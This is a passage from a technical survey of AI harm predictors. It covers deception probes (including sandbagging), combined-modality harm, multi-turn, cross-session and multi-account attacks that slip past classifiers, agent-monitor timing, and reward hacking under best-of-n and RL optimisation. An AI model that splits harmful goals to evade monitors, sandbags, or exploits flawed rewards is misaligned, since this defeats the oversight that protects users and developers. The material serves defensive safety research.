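Natarajan and colleagues then varied the instructions. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. They wrote pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, along with some controls and general variations. The single probe that scored best on a small validation set raised the average AUROC by 0.032, to 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108,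 to 0.797.

The larger gain is an upper limit, because the researchers chose each best probe using the same data they used to measure its performance. When they chose the best probe on half a dataset, it was also the best on the other half only 45% of the time. In tests with 16 synthetic datasets, one for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases but was among the top three in only 8. Targeting seems to help, but a developer who knows what kind of deception to expect can't be sure the matching probe is the right one.

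Even the best targeted probes did far worse than probes trained on the datasets themselves. The standard probe transferred badly to one dataset, in which the model is under pressure to contradict facts it knows. Its AUROC there was 0.374, so it tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. The best targeted probe reached 0.697.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) show that the original training data can contain a much better direction. They trained linear probes on role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on other kinds of deception. The probes had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports that conceal insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly.

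A further experiment restricted the probe to a subset of the top 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A search added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved results on the new task. With 14 or 15 components on average, the AUROC rose to 0.929 for insider trading and 0.832 for sandbagging. The search used labels from the new task to choose components, but the probe's weights still came only from the role-playing data. The original probe had therefore failed partly because it also used directions that worked only for role-playing.

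The original probe gave the most weight to components other than these useful ones, and a probe restricted to those heavily weighted components transferred about as badly as the original. This is a serious problem for a developer, because the training data alone don't show which components to drop.

Yoo and Skapars tried to solve this without labels from the new task. For each component, a language model read the training examples at the two extremes, described the difference between them, and rated how likely it was to generalise. Using only the 19 components with the highest ratings raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 for insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 for sandbagging. They tested one language model and one source of training data, so it is unclear how often such ratings would help. Even a probe trained on sandbagging examples reached only 0.869 with the top 100 components,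 so a nonlinear probe might do better there.

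## Harm that appears only in combination or in context

Better training data helps only if the predictor's input contains whatever makes the request harmful. Sometimes the input contains only part of this, and the rest is in a picture, an earlier message, another session or the world outside the text. The table gives a harmless-looking example of each. "Unit of judgement" means how much material a predictor scores at once.

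| Where the harm lies | Example | What the predictor would have to see | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of one input | "Love the way you smell today", printed over a photograph of a skunk | Both parts and how they relate | A better predictor |
| Turns of a conversation | A kind message to a former partner, then the best time to send it, then follow-ups in case of silence | The conversation so far | A larger unit of judgement |
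| Separate requests | A login page in one session, a password reminder in another | Every session of the same person or group | A still larger unit, which requires stored records |
| Facts outside the text | "Test this server for weaknesses" | Who is asking, and whether the server's owner agreed | Outside information |

### Captions and pictures

The skunk example comes from *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a dataset of 10,000 memes. For each hateful meme, annotators looked for a small change to the picture or caption that would remove the hate. Replacing the skunk with roses turns the caption into a compliment, and changing the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell" makes the meme a remark about skunks. In the test set, 40% of the memes are hateful only in combination and another 40% are harmless counterparts made this way, so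 a predictor that uses only the picture or only the caption can't do well.

Half of the test memes are hateful, so random guessing gets 50% right. Models given only the picture got about 52.5% right, and a model given only the caption got 62.8%. Averaging the scores of a picture model and a caption model raised this to 63.2%. The best model given the picture and caption together got 69.5%, and human annotators got 84.7%.

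Averaging has the same limit as the weighted sums in the bookkeeping example. Suppose a second mean meme has the caption "look how many people love you" over a tumbleweed, and that both memes would be harmless if their captions were swapped. The swap doesn't change the sum of all four scores, so a system that flags both mean memes must also flag at least one of the harmless ones.

Current safety classifiers do much better on these memes. In the comparison in *SingGuard* (2026), the best F1 is 0.87 on Hateful Memes and 1.0 on pictures of violence, where the harm doesn't depend on a combination.

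Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026), in *VLSU*, measured the parts and the whole separately. Annotators rated the picture, the text and the pair as safe, borderline or unsafe for each of 8,187 items. One item combines a photograph of a rooftop with the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Models were about 90% accurate when the picture, the text and the pair were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% accurate when two safe parts made an unsafe pair. Over the whole dataset, accuracy was also lower for pairs than for either part:

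| Model | Picture alone | Text alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.2% | 80.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 69.8% | 75.2% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4o | 71.8% | 79.0% | 51.3% |

Only some of these errors come from failing to combine the two parts. In 34% of its wrong verdicts on pairs, the model had judged both parts correctly, and in the rest it had misjudged at least one. The three-way rating is also strict, because calling an unsafe pair borderline counts as an error.

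*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how models combine pictures and words. Real memes often refer to the same people and events, so a model can do well by remembering them. To avoid this, the researchers made 1,630 captioned pictures that can be understood without such knowledge. In one, a machine emits banknotes above the words "look like a million bucks", which suggests counterfeiting. GPT-5.5 scored 81 on macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes), while six open models scored between 46 and 67.

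The open models described the pictures and captions adequately at least 87.5% of the time, but they explained what made the pair harmful in only 52% to 76% of cases. Instructing them to describe each part first and then relate the two raised their scores by 17.5 points on average, so they evidently had some of this ability but didn't fully apply it without the instruction. On Hateful Memes, the same instruction helped three of the six models and hurt the other three.

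The models are weaker near the real boundary than these averages indicate. The test included 457 pairs of items with the same picture but different captions, where one item was harmful and the other harmless. No tested combination of model and instructions classified both items correctly in more than 35% of the pairs.

### Tests that one part can solve

A high score on such a benchmark doesn't prove that a model combines the request with the scene. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) examines MSSBench, which pairs the same request with a safe or a dangerous scene. For example, a user asks for camera settings for moving trains, either from above a rail yard or while standing on the track. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 88.4% of 1,200 cases correctly and GPT-6.1 Sol 74.2%. A rule that called a picture unsafe if its longer side exceeded 640 pixels got 82.3%, matching or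 beating six of the seven commercial models. The rule worked because the safe and unsafe photographs came from different sources.

On 88 pairs with matched picture sizes, the rule's accuracy fell to 50%, while Claude Opus 5.5 reached 92.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol 71.0%, so the strongest model probably does use the scene. But developers want harm predictors that take little compute, and fourteen open models with at most 9.7 billion parameters scored only 51% to 75% on the full set.

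Part of the small models' trouble is a badly placed threshold. Qwen3.5-2B gave the dangerous scene the higher score in 88.0% of pairs, but only 69.8% of its verdicts were correct. Barrios and Barrios split this gap into three terms:

$$R - A = (A^* - A) + (\mathrm{AUROC} - A^*) + (R - \mathrm{AUROC}) ,$$

where $R$ is the share of pairs in the right order, $A$ is the accuracy at the model's own threshold and $A^*$ is the accuracy at the best single threshold. For Qwen3.5-2B the terms are about 9, 7 and 2 points. A new threshold can recover at most the 9 points. The 7 points require scores that overlap less. The last 2 exist only within pairs, so using them requires other scenes for the same request, and a deployed system normally has just one.

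Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, designed a test that requires both the picture and the request. It has 600 groups of four cases, made by pairing a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to describe something and a request to act. For example, the scenes could be a fresh dish and a spoiled one, and only serving the spoiled dish is unsafe. A rule that uses only the picture or only the request can rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. It can still have an AUROC of 0.83, because a picture-only rule ties the unsafe case with one harmless case and ranks it above the other two, which gives $(\tfrac12+1+1)/3$.

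Linear probes on the middle layers of two vision-language models ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% and 93.0% of groups, so they must use both the picture and the text. However, a probe can pick out the unsafe case just by adding evidence of a hazardous scene to evidence of a request to act. Probes on activations that the models computed separately for the picture and the text reached 93.0% and 85.9%. No group pairs a hazardous scene with an unrelated action, such as a spoiled dish with a question about folding napkins, so the results don't show whether a probe can tell which action is dangerous in which scene, which was the difficulty in the skunk and tumbleweed examples.

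Zhang and colleagues also found that the labels in five public benchmarks could be predicted, to varying degrees, from the pictures alone. When they trained probes on the pictures of one benchmark and tested them on another, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.67. The probes ranked the examples so poorly that changing the threshold could not fix the problem.

### Judging an answer together with its request

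Even an excellent predictor fails in a conversation if it doesn't get the earlier messages. *HRGuard* (2026) studies assistants that help users manipulate someone close to them. The assistants' answers often sound polite and caring, and the harm is in the timing, personal detail and follow-up. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared how three assistants responded when a simulated user spread a harmful aim over several turns and when the same aim was stated in one request. All three were much more harmful over several turns, including models that had looked robust to the single request. Yet safety researchers still mostly score single turns, according to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026).

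Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for requests and another for answers, and Anthropic later directly tested classifying a larger unit of text. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of an answer about "food flavorings" that looks harmless unless one has read the request, which made the phrase a code name for chemical reagents. A classifier that reads only answers must give this answer the same score whether the request was about cooking or chemistry.

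In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced both with a single exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, each time together with the conversation so far. This required no special training, because they used a standard request classifier and gave it more text as input. The new system uses about 50% more compute than the old one because a larger classifier now checks the answers.

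Both systems were set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, and testers attacked them. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system (0.0187 per thousand) and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one (0.0089 per thousand).

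That is a reduction by half, but the counts are small. If the systems had been equally vulnerable and the discoveries independent, the new system would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the new one checked answers with a larger classifier as well as more context. The coded answer is stronger evidence for the larger unit than these counts are, because the answer alone lacks the information needed to recognise it.

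Seeing the whole conversation isn't always enough, since the probes of Kramár and colleagues read entire conversations and still missed many multi-turn attacks.

### When an agent's actions become harmful

A predictor that waits for the whole transcript may be right too late, since nobody can recall stolen data. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some of them, a user spreads a harmful goal over several requests, typically seven, that look harmless one by one. The researchers marked a window in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful up to the step that carries out the goal. The share of harmful transcripts that a monitor flags then has three parts:

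$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{harmful}) = \rho_{\text{early}} + \rho_{\text{timed}} + \rho_{\text{late}} .$$

A first flag counts towards $\rho_{\text{timed}}$ only if it falls inside the window, because an earlier flag interrupts work that is still harmless and a later one comes after the damage is done.

On the spread-out goals, monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.95. But all 17 monitor set-ups were poor at placing their first flag inside the window, whose median length was 10 messages. A good AUROC on whole transcripts therefore doesn't show that a monitor can stop the harm in time. One language model wrote the agent's messages and simulated its tools, so real transcripts may be easier or harder to monitor.

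How well a monitor works also depends on what it judges. In other transcripts, the harmful instruction came from a tool's output instead of the user. On these transcripts, monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.99, while monitors that judged the messages' content had an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing.

### Requests in separate sessions

A language model normally starts each session afresh, but the user keeps everything that earlier sessions produced. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured the effect in 1,080 runs with nine models and two harmful goals. They counted a run as successful if it produced at least half of what the goal required. The success rate was 18.7% when they submitted the parts of a goal in one prompt, 26% when they spread the parts over several turns, and 37.4% when they used separate sessions. Two of the models showed no meaningful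 increase.

Magnet, the proposed remedy, scores users instead of sessions. Experts list the components that each kind of attack requires, and the system records which of these each session produced. Once a component has appeared, it stays on the user's list, and the system flags the user when the list includes a set fraction of the components for any one attack. Harmless sessions therefore can't dilute the evidence, as they would if the system averaged session scores.

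A list that only grows has a cost, though. Suppose an attack requires five components, and each harmless session has an independent 1% chance of producing any given one. After 10 sessions, an innocent user has all five with a probability of about 1 in 125,000. After 200 sessions, the probability is

$$\big(1 - 0.99^{200}\big)^5 \approx 0.49 .$$

Half of the heaviest users would look like attackers. The system would need to delete old entries or require other evidence, but deleting entries helps an attacker who is willing to wait.

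Per-user records also fail if the attacker has several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that a monitor that checked each transcript separately caught only about 20% of cyber misuse spread across accounts, at a modest false positive rate. It caught almost all misuse contained in one transcript. They then built a monitor that groups similar requests from all accounts and adds up weak signs of misuse within each group. If a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the related transcripts together.

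This method caught misuse about 30% earlier in the attack than standard monitoring did, with almost no added delay for about 99% of traffic. The researchers hid the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. The advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew, and a large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack.

### The same words from different people

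Even a provider that stores every conversation doesn't know whether a server's owner has agreed to a test. In July 2026, Anthropic described four categories of cybersecurity request that the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 are meant to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, moving stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until better controls can limit access to known good actors |
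| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false positives |

The difficulty is greatest in the second category. Security professionals do this work every day, and it looks like an attack because it imitates one. Anthropic writes that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A request may omit either fact or state it falsely.

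The line between high and low risk also depends on what other widely available models can do, which isn't in the text. Finding a certain flaw is high-risk while no other such model can do it, and becomes low-risk once several can. A classifier's training labels can therefore become outdated even if what users write doesn't change.

Suppose 5% of the people who send a particular request are attackers. The best possible predictor that sees only the text then gives every sender a score of 0.05. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 99, passing the request has an expected loss of $0.05 \times 99 = 4.95$ and blocking it has an expected loss of 0.95, so the system should block it even though 19 of 20 senders are honest.

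Verified access can reduce the cost because it adds the missing information. Suppose a verification process accepts 98% of honest senders and 2% of attackers. Among verified senders, the share of attackers is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.02}{0.05 \times 0.02 + 0.95 \times 0.98} \approx 0.1\% ,$$

which is below the threshold of 1%, so their requests can pass. Among the rest, 72% are attackers, and the system blocks them. The expected cost per request falls from 0.95 to about 0.12.

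The improvement depends entirely on how much more often the process approves honest people than attackers. A sentence in the prompt that claims permission is nearly useless, since an attacker can type it as easily as anyone else. Checking identity works better, but an approved company might still test a server whose owner never agreed, and a thief might use an approved account. If 20% of attackers got through instead of 2%, they would make up 1.06% of verified senders, which is just above the threshold, and the system would have to block verified senders too.

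## Reward models when outputs are chosen for their score

The error rates so far describe inputs that arose independently of the predictor's score. Conditions are harder for reward models because developers use their scores to choose outputs or to train the model that writes them. This favors outputs whose scores are too high, so errors that are rare among random outputs become common among chosen ones. An attacker who rewords a request until a safety classifier lets it through produces the same effect.

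### A rare error in best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the system shows the one with the highest reward. Suppose the reward equals the true value for 499 answers in 500, and these values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1 in 500 gives dangerous medical advice in a confident tone. The reward model scores that tone as a sign of quality, so the answer gets a reward of 6 although its true value is −3.

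An ordinary test would barely reveal this flaw, because the reward model ranks 99.6% of random pairs correctly. But a dangerous answer's reward of 6 is higher than the reward of almost every ordinary answer, so the system shows a dangerous answer whenever one is among the $n$ draws, which happens with probability $1-0.998^n$.

| Answers drawn | Chance that the chosen answer is dangerous | Average reward | Average true value |
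|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 40 | 7.7% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 18% | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 5.6 | −2.2 |

Up to about 40 draws, the better ordinary answers outweigh the dangerous ones. After that, the true value falls while the reward keeps rising, so a developer who watches only the reward would think the answers were still improving.

Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any answer by at most $n$, which gives a rough idea of how large a test has to be. If dangerous answers make up no more than 0.005% of random answers, they will stay below 5% at $n = 1{,}000$. Confirming this with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 random answers, none of them dangerous, by the same calculation that gave 59 harmless cases. Something better than the reward model has to judge those answers.

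### True quality and a spurious feature

Developers can also change the language model itself, using reinforcement learning. Usually they maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) .$$

The penalty is $\kappa$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model's output distribution from the starting model's. The optimal trained model gives each output $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\kappa}$, where $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability of $y$ and $r(y)$ is its reward, so a smaller $\kappa$ means stronger optimisation.

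Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits the reward into two parts:

$$r = a\,q + (1-a)\,s ,$$

where $q$ is the probability that an output is really acceptable and $s$ is a spurious feature that happened to go with approval in the preference data. His example has $a = 0.6$ and three possible answers to one prompt.

| Answer | Share before training | True acceptability $q$ | Spurious feature $s$ | Reward $r$ |
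|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, reward and acceptability are positively correlated, and 74.3% of answers are acceptable. By the formula above, moderate training raises acceptance to 82% at $\kappa = 0.1$ and to a peak of about 86% near $\kappa = 0.035$. Acceptance then falls to 78% at 0.01, 55% at 0.005, and 40% as $\kappa$ approaches zero, where the model gives only the third answer. Training leaves the model worse than it started only if $\kappa$ is below about 0.008. This threshold is low because the third answer's lead is just 0.02, and a larger overestimate would raise it.

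If goals are likely to change, Gans generally favours keeping the model broad and applying preferences afterwards, for instance by choosing among its outputs. But this doesn't help against a wrong reward. In his example, best-of-100 sampling from the untrained model would pick the third answer 87% of the time.

### How true reward rises and then falls

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both rewards. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then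 fell.

With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ for the distance from the starting model, two simple formulas fit the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d) .$$

Each setting has its own constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Under the first formula, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence at the peak. Under the second, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak.

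Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The divergence of best-of-n sampling is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so the range covered by the results grew from a divergence of about 6 to about 10.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence, so its effect on gold reward was the same as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

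Random noise in the reward can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy is the true reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both are normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true reward. If the variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The true reward falls short of the proxy but never goes down, so a decline needs some other kind of error, such as the rare, gross overestimate in the medical example.

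### What later work changed

Some newer methods train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that this doesn't remove the problem. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

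*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a simple formula for the effect of more preference data, something the 2022 study lacked. With $M$ comparisons and a permitted divergence of $K$, the gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$.

Their argument starts with a large set of possible answers whose true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $p$ of the answers suits any given prompt. Whatever the data, a divergence of $K$ can raise the average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The comparisons set a second limit. They involve at most $2M$ different answers, and nothing is known about the rest, so the best anyone can do is to pick the top answer among the roughly $2pM$ that suit the prompt. Together,

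$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}} .$$

The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units. If $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on the gain by 38%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The good fit is a little surprising, because the theory treats answers as unrelated, whereas a real reward model learns about one answer from similar ones. The bound limits how much optimisation can gain, but not how much harm it can do beyond that point.

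### When the distance penalty fails

The KL penalty relies on a model having to move far from its starting point to exploit a bad reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether this holds depends on how often extreme reward errors occur. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that they become rare very quickly as their size increases, relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit. If they are heavy-tailed, some models earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model.

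Suppose a model behaves like the starting model, except that in a small share $\varepsilon$ of cases it produces an output whose reward is too high by more than $t$. Average reward rises by roughly $\varepsilon t$, and the divergence from the starting model is at most $\varepsilon \ln(1/P)$, where $P$ is the probability that the starting model produces such an output.

For normally distributed errors, $\ln(1/P)$ is about $t^2/2$, so reward rises by only about $2/t$ points per unit of divergence, and seeking out extreme errors gains little. If the errors have a heavy tail, with $P = 1/t^2$, the gain per unit of divergence is at least $t/(2\ln t)$ points, which grows without limit. With $t$ at one million and $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 1,000, average reward rises by about 1,000 for a divergence of less than 0.03, compared with a divergence of 5.9 for best-of-1,000 sampling. True quality barely changes,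 because 999 outputs in 1,000 are the same as before. However heavily divergence is penalized, a large enough $t$ makes the gain in reward exceed the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of actual reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, so their result is mainly a warning about future sources of reward. But light tails don't guarantee that strong selection will produce good answers. In the medical example, no error exceeds 9 points, yet strong selection still made the answers much worse because the overrated answers were also the bad ones.

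### Subtracting uncertainty

Instead of penalising distance in general, a developer can penalise outputs whose reward is doubtful. This approach, known as pessimism, replaces the reward $r(y)$ with

$$r(y) - \lambda\,u(y) ,$$

where $u(y)$ is an estimate of the uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts.

Pessimism comes with a guarantee if the uncertainty is honest. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, and suppose the error $|r(y) - r^*(y)|$ is at most $\lambda u(y)$ for every output. If $\hat y$ has the highest penalised reward, then for any alternative $y$

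$$r^*(\hat y) \ \ge\ r(\hat y) - \lambda u(\hat y) \ \ge\ r(y) - \lambda u(y) \ \ge\ r^*(y) - 2\lambda u(y) .$$

The outer steps use the bound on the error, and the middle step uses the fact that $\hat y$ was chosen over $y$. The chosen output is therefore at most $2\lambda u(y)$ worse than any alternative $y$. This guarantee is useful even if the reward model is badly wrong about strange outputs, provided the estimated uncertainty $u$ is high for those outputs and reasonably low for some good ones. Methods differ mainly in how they estimate $u$.

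**Ensembles** use disagreement. The developer trains several reward models and takes their mean, their lowest reward, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\kappa \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\kappa}\big] ,$$

where the average runs over the members. A very large $\kappa$ gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest reward. If the rewards are normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus $\sigma^2/2\kappa$. For simplicity, the derivation sets $\kappa$ equal to the weight of the KL penalty, but the two could differ.

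Suppose eight of the ten models in an ensemble give an answer a reward of 2 and the other two give it −4. The mean is 0.8, which gives little weight to the two low rewards. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the exact formula gives −3.2, while the variance version gives −5.6, lower than any single model's reward. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. Hahami and colleagues put its typical relative error at 71% for five models, and the formula behind that figure implies that reducing the error to 10% would take about 200.

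**Probabilistic reward models** estimate uncertainty within a single model. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURM, a model trained to output a mean and a standard deviation for each answer's reward. An answer's uncertainty $u$ is the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The PURM experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with three values of the penalty weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, the language model did about as well as with a standard reward model. It did best with $\lambda = 10$. With $\lambda = 50$, the penalty outweighed the reward and the language model failed to learn a stable strategy. The next table compares PURM at $\lambda = 10$ with a standard reward model and ensembles of five. The win rate is the share of the language model's answers that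 GPT-4o-mini preferred to GPT-4o's, and it was 14.6% before training.

| Reward model | Training steps before the win rate peaked | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 640 | 49.1% |
| Ensemble, mean | 896 | 47.0% |
| Ensemble, lowest reward | 896 | 50.3% |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| PURM | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline but hardly raised the peak. The comparison somewhat favours PURM, because Sun and colleagues tried several penalty weights for it but took the ensemble's weight from an earlier paper.

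Measuring uncertainty by overlap also has the odd effect that an answer with an exceptionally high reward counts as certain, because its reward distribution overlaps with hardly any others. In the medical example, if every reward has a standard deviation of 1, an average answer has an uncertainty of about 0.89 and the dangerous one about 0.02. With $\lambda = 10$, the penalty would widen the dangerous answer's lead over an average one from 6 points to nearly 15, so PURM's better win rate can't come from catching errors of this kind.

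**Distance in feature space** treats unfamiliar outputs as doubtful. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model, InfoRM, to compress each answer into a vector that keeps what predicts people's preferences and drops as much else as possible. The penalty is the Mahalanobis distance between this vector $s$ and the starting model's answers:

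$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)} ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of those answers. Dividing by the covariance means that a small shift counts for a lot in a direction where the original answers barely vary. Unlike the KL penalty, the distance allows entirely new wording as long as the compressed vector stays in familiar territory.

In tests with Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 compared the resulting language model with others:

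| InfoRM with the distance penalty against | Helpfulness prompts: won / lost | Harmlessness prompts: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 59.8% / 10.9% | 65.8% / 6.4% |
| Standard reward model with KL penalty | 66.3% / 9.6% | 42.8% / 16.1% |
| Ensemble, lowest reward | 45.5% / 16.7% | 51.3% / 14.9% |
| InfoRM without the distance penalty | 28.2% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 16.3% |

The last row isolates the effect of the penalty. The penalty made little difference to helpfulness but a clear difference to harmlessness, where training had produced more bad answers with high rewards. Much of the advantage over the other methods came from the compressed reward model itself.

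Miao and colleagues found that answers that exploited the reward model were clear outliers in InfoRM's vectors, but not reliably in a standard reward model's features. A developer therefore can't simply add this penalty to an existing reward model. GPT-4 identified the exploiting answers from a list of known symptoms, such as excessive caution and repetition, so the evidence doesn't cover exploits that no one has described yet.

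### When the uncertainty is small and the reward is wrong

All three methods need uncertainty to be large wherever the reward is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) explicitly assumes that the expected size of the reward error is at most some increasing function of the uncertainty. Singha's method did well in grid worlds and on simulated robots, but those tests don't show whether the assumption holds for language models.

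For ensembles it is easy to see how it fails. Write member $i$'s reward as

$$r_i(y) = r^*(y) + b(y) + e_i(y) ,$$

where all members share the error $b$ and each has its own error $e_i$. Disagreement reflects only the $e_i$. Adding members averages those out and leaves $b$ untouched.

Suppose five reward models score the dangerous medical answer. If one gives it 6 and the others correctly give it −3, the mean is −1.2 and best-of-n sampling will almost never choose it. If all five give it 6, the mean and the lowest reward are both 6 and the variance is zero, so every ensemble rule chooses it 86% of the time at $n = 1{,}000$, the same rate as with a single reward model.

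In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards worked better than those whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. But even the more varied ensembles did not prevent several kinds of exploitation, because all the members made similar mistakes. One would expect such mistakes if the members learn from the same preference data and the data favour a spurious feature.

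Later researchers have looked for ensembles that need fewer computing resources or are more varied. According to the review in *UMM-RM* (2025), small trainable additions to a shared model (LoRA) protect better than separate final layers, and other work stresses diversity in the reward signals. Diversity helps to the extent that it makes the models' errors differ. Varying the random seed does little to achieve this if the labels are biased.

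Sun and colleagues tested the assumption more directly. Their five-member ensemble showed about the same disagreement on familiar chat data as on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text, so its disagreement gave little indication that the material was new. PURM's uncertainty did rise on the new material. Sun and colleagues also reversed some of the preferences in the training data. PURM's uncertainty rose as the reversed share approached half, then fell beyond that as the model learned the reversed preference. This is reasonable for a measure of inconsistency in the labels, but it means that a reward model trained on consistently wrong labels can be wrong while reporting low uncertainty.

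Distance from the starting model has a similar problem, because it misses bad answers that resemble that model's usual ones and penalises good answers that don't. Disagreement and distance can still serve as warning signs, which is a weaker use than relying on them to correct the reward.

### Whether cautious training can backfire

Developers often train a language model offline, on a fixed set of preferences, and then online, on rewards for its own new outputs. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conservative offline stage makes the model more likely to exploit the reward model later. This is unexpected, because a conservative stage keeps the model close to its starting point, which should make exploitation less likely.

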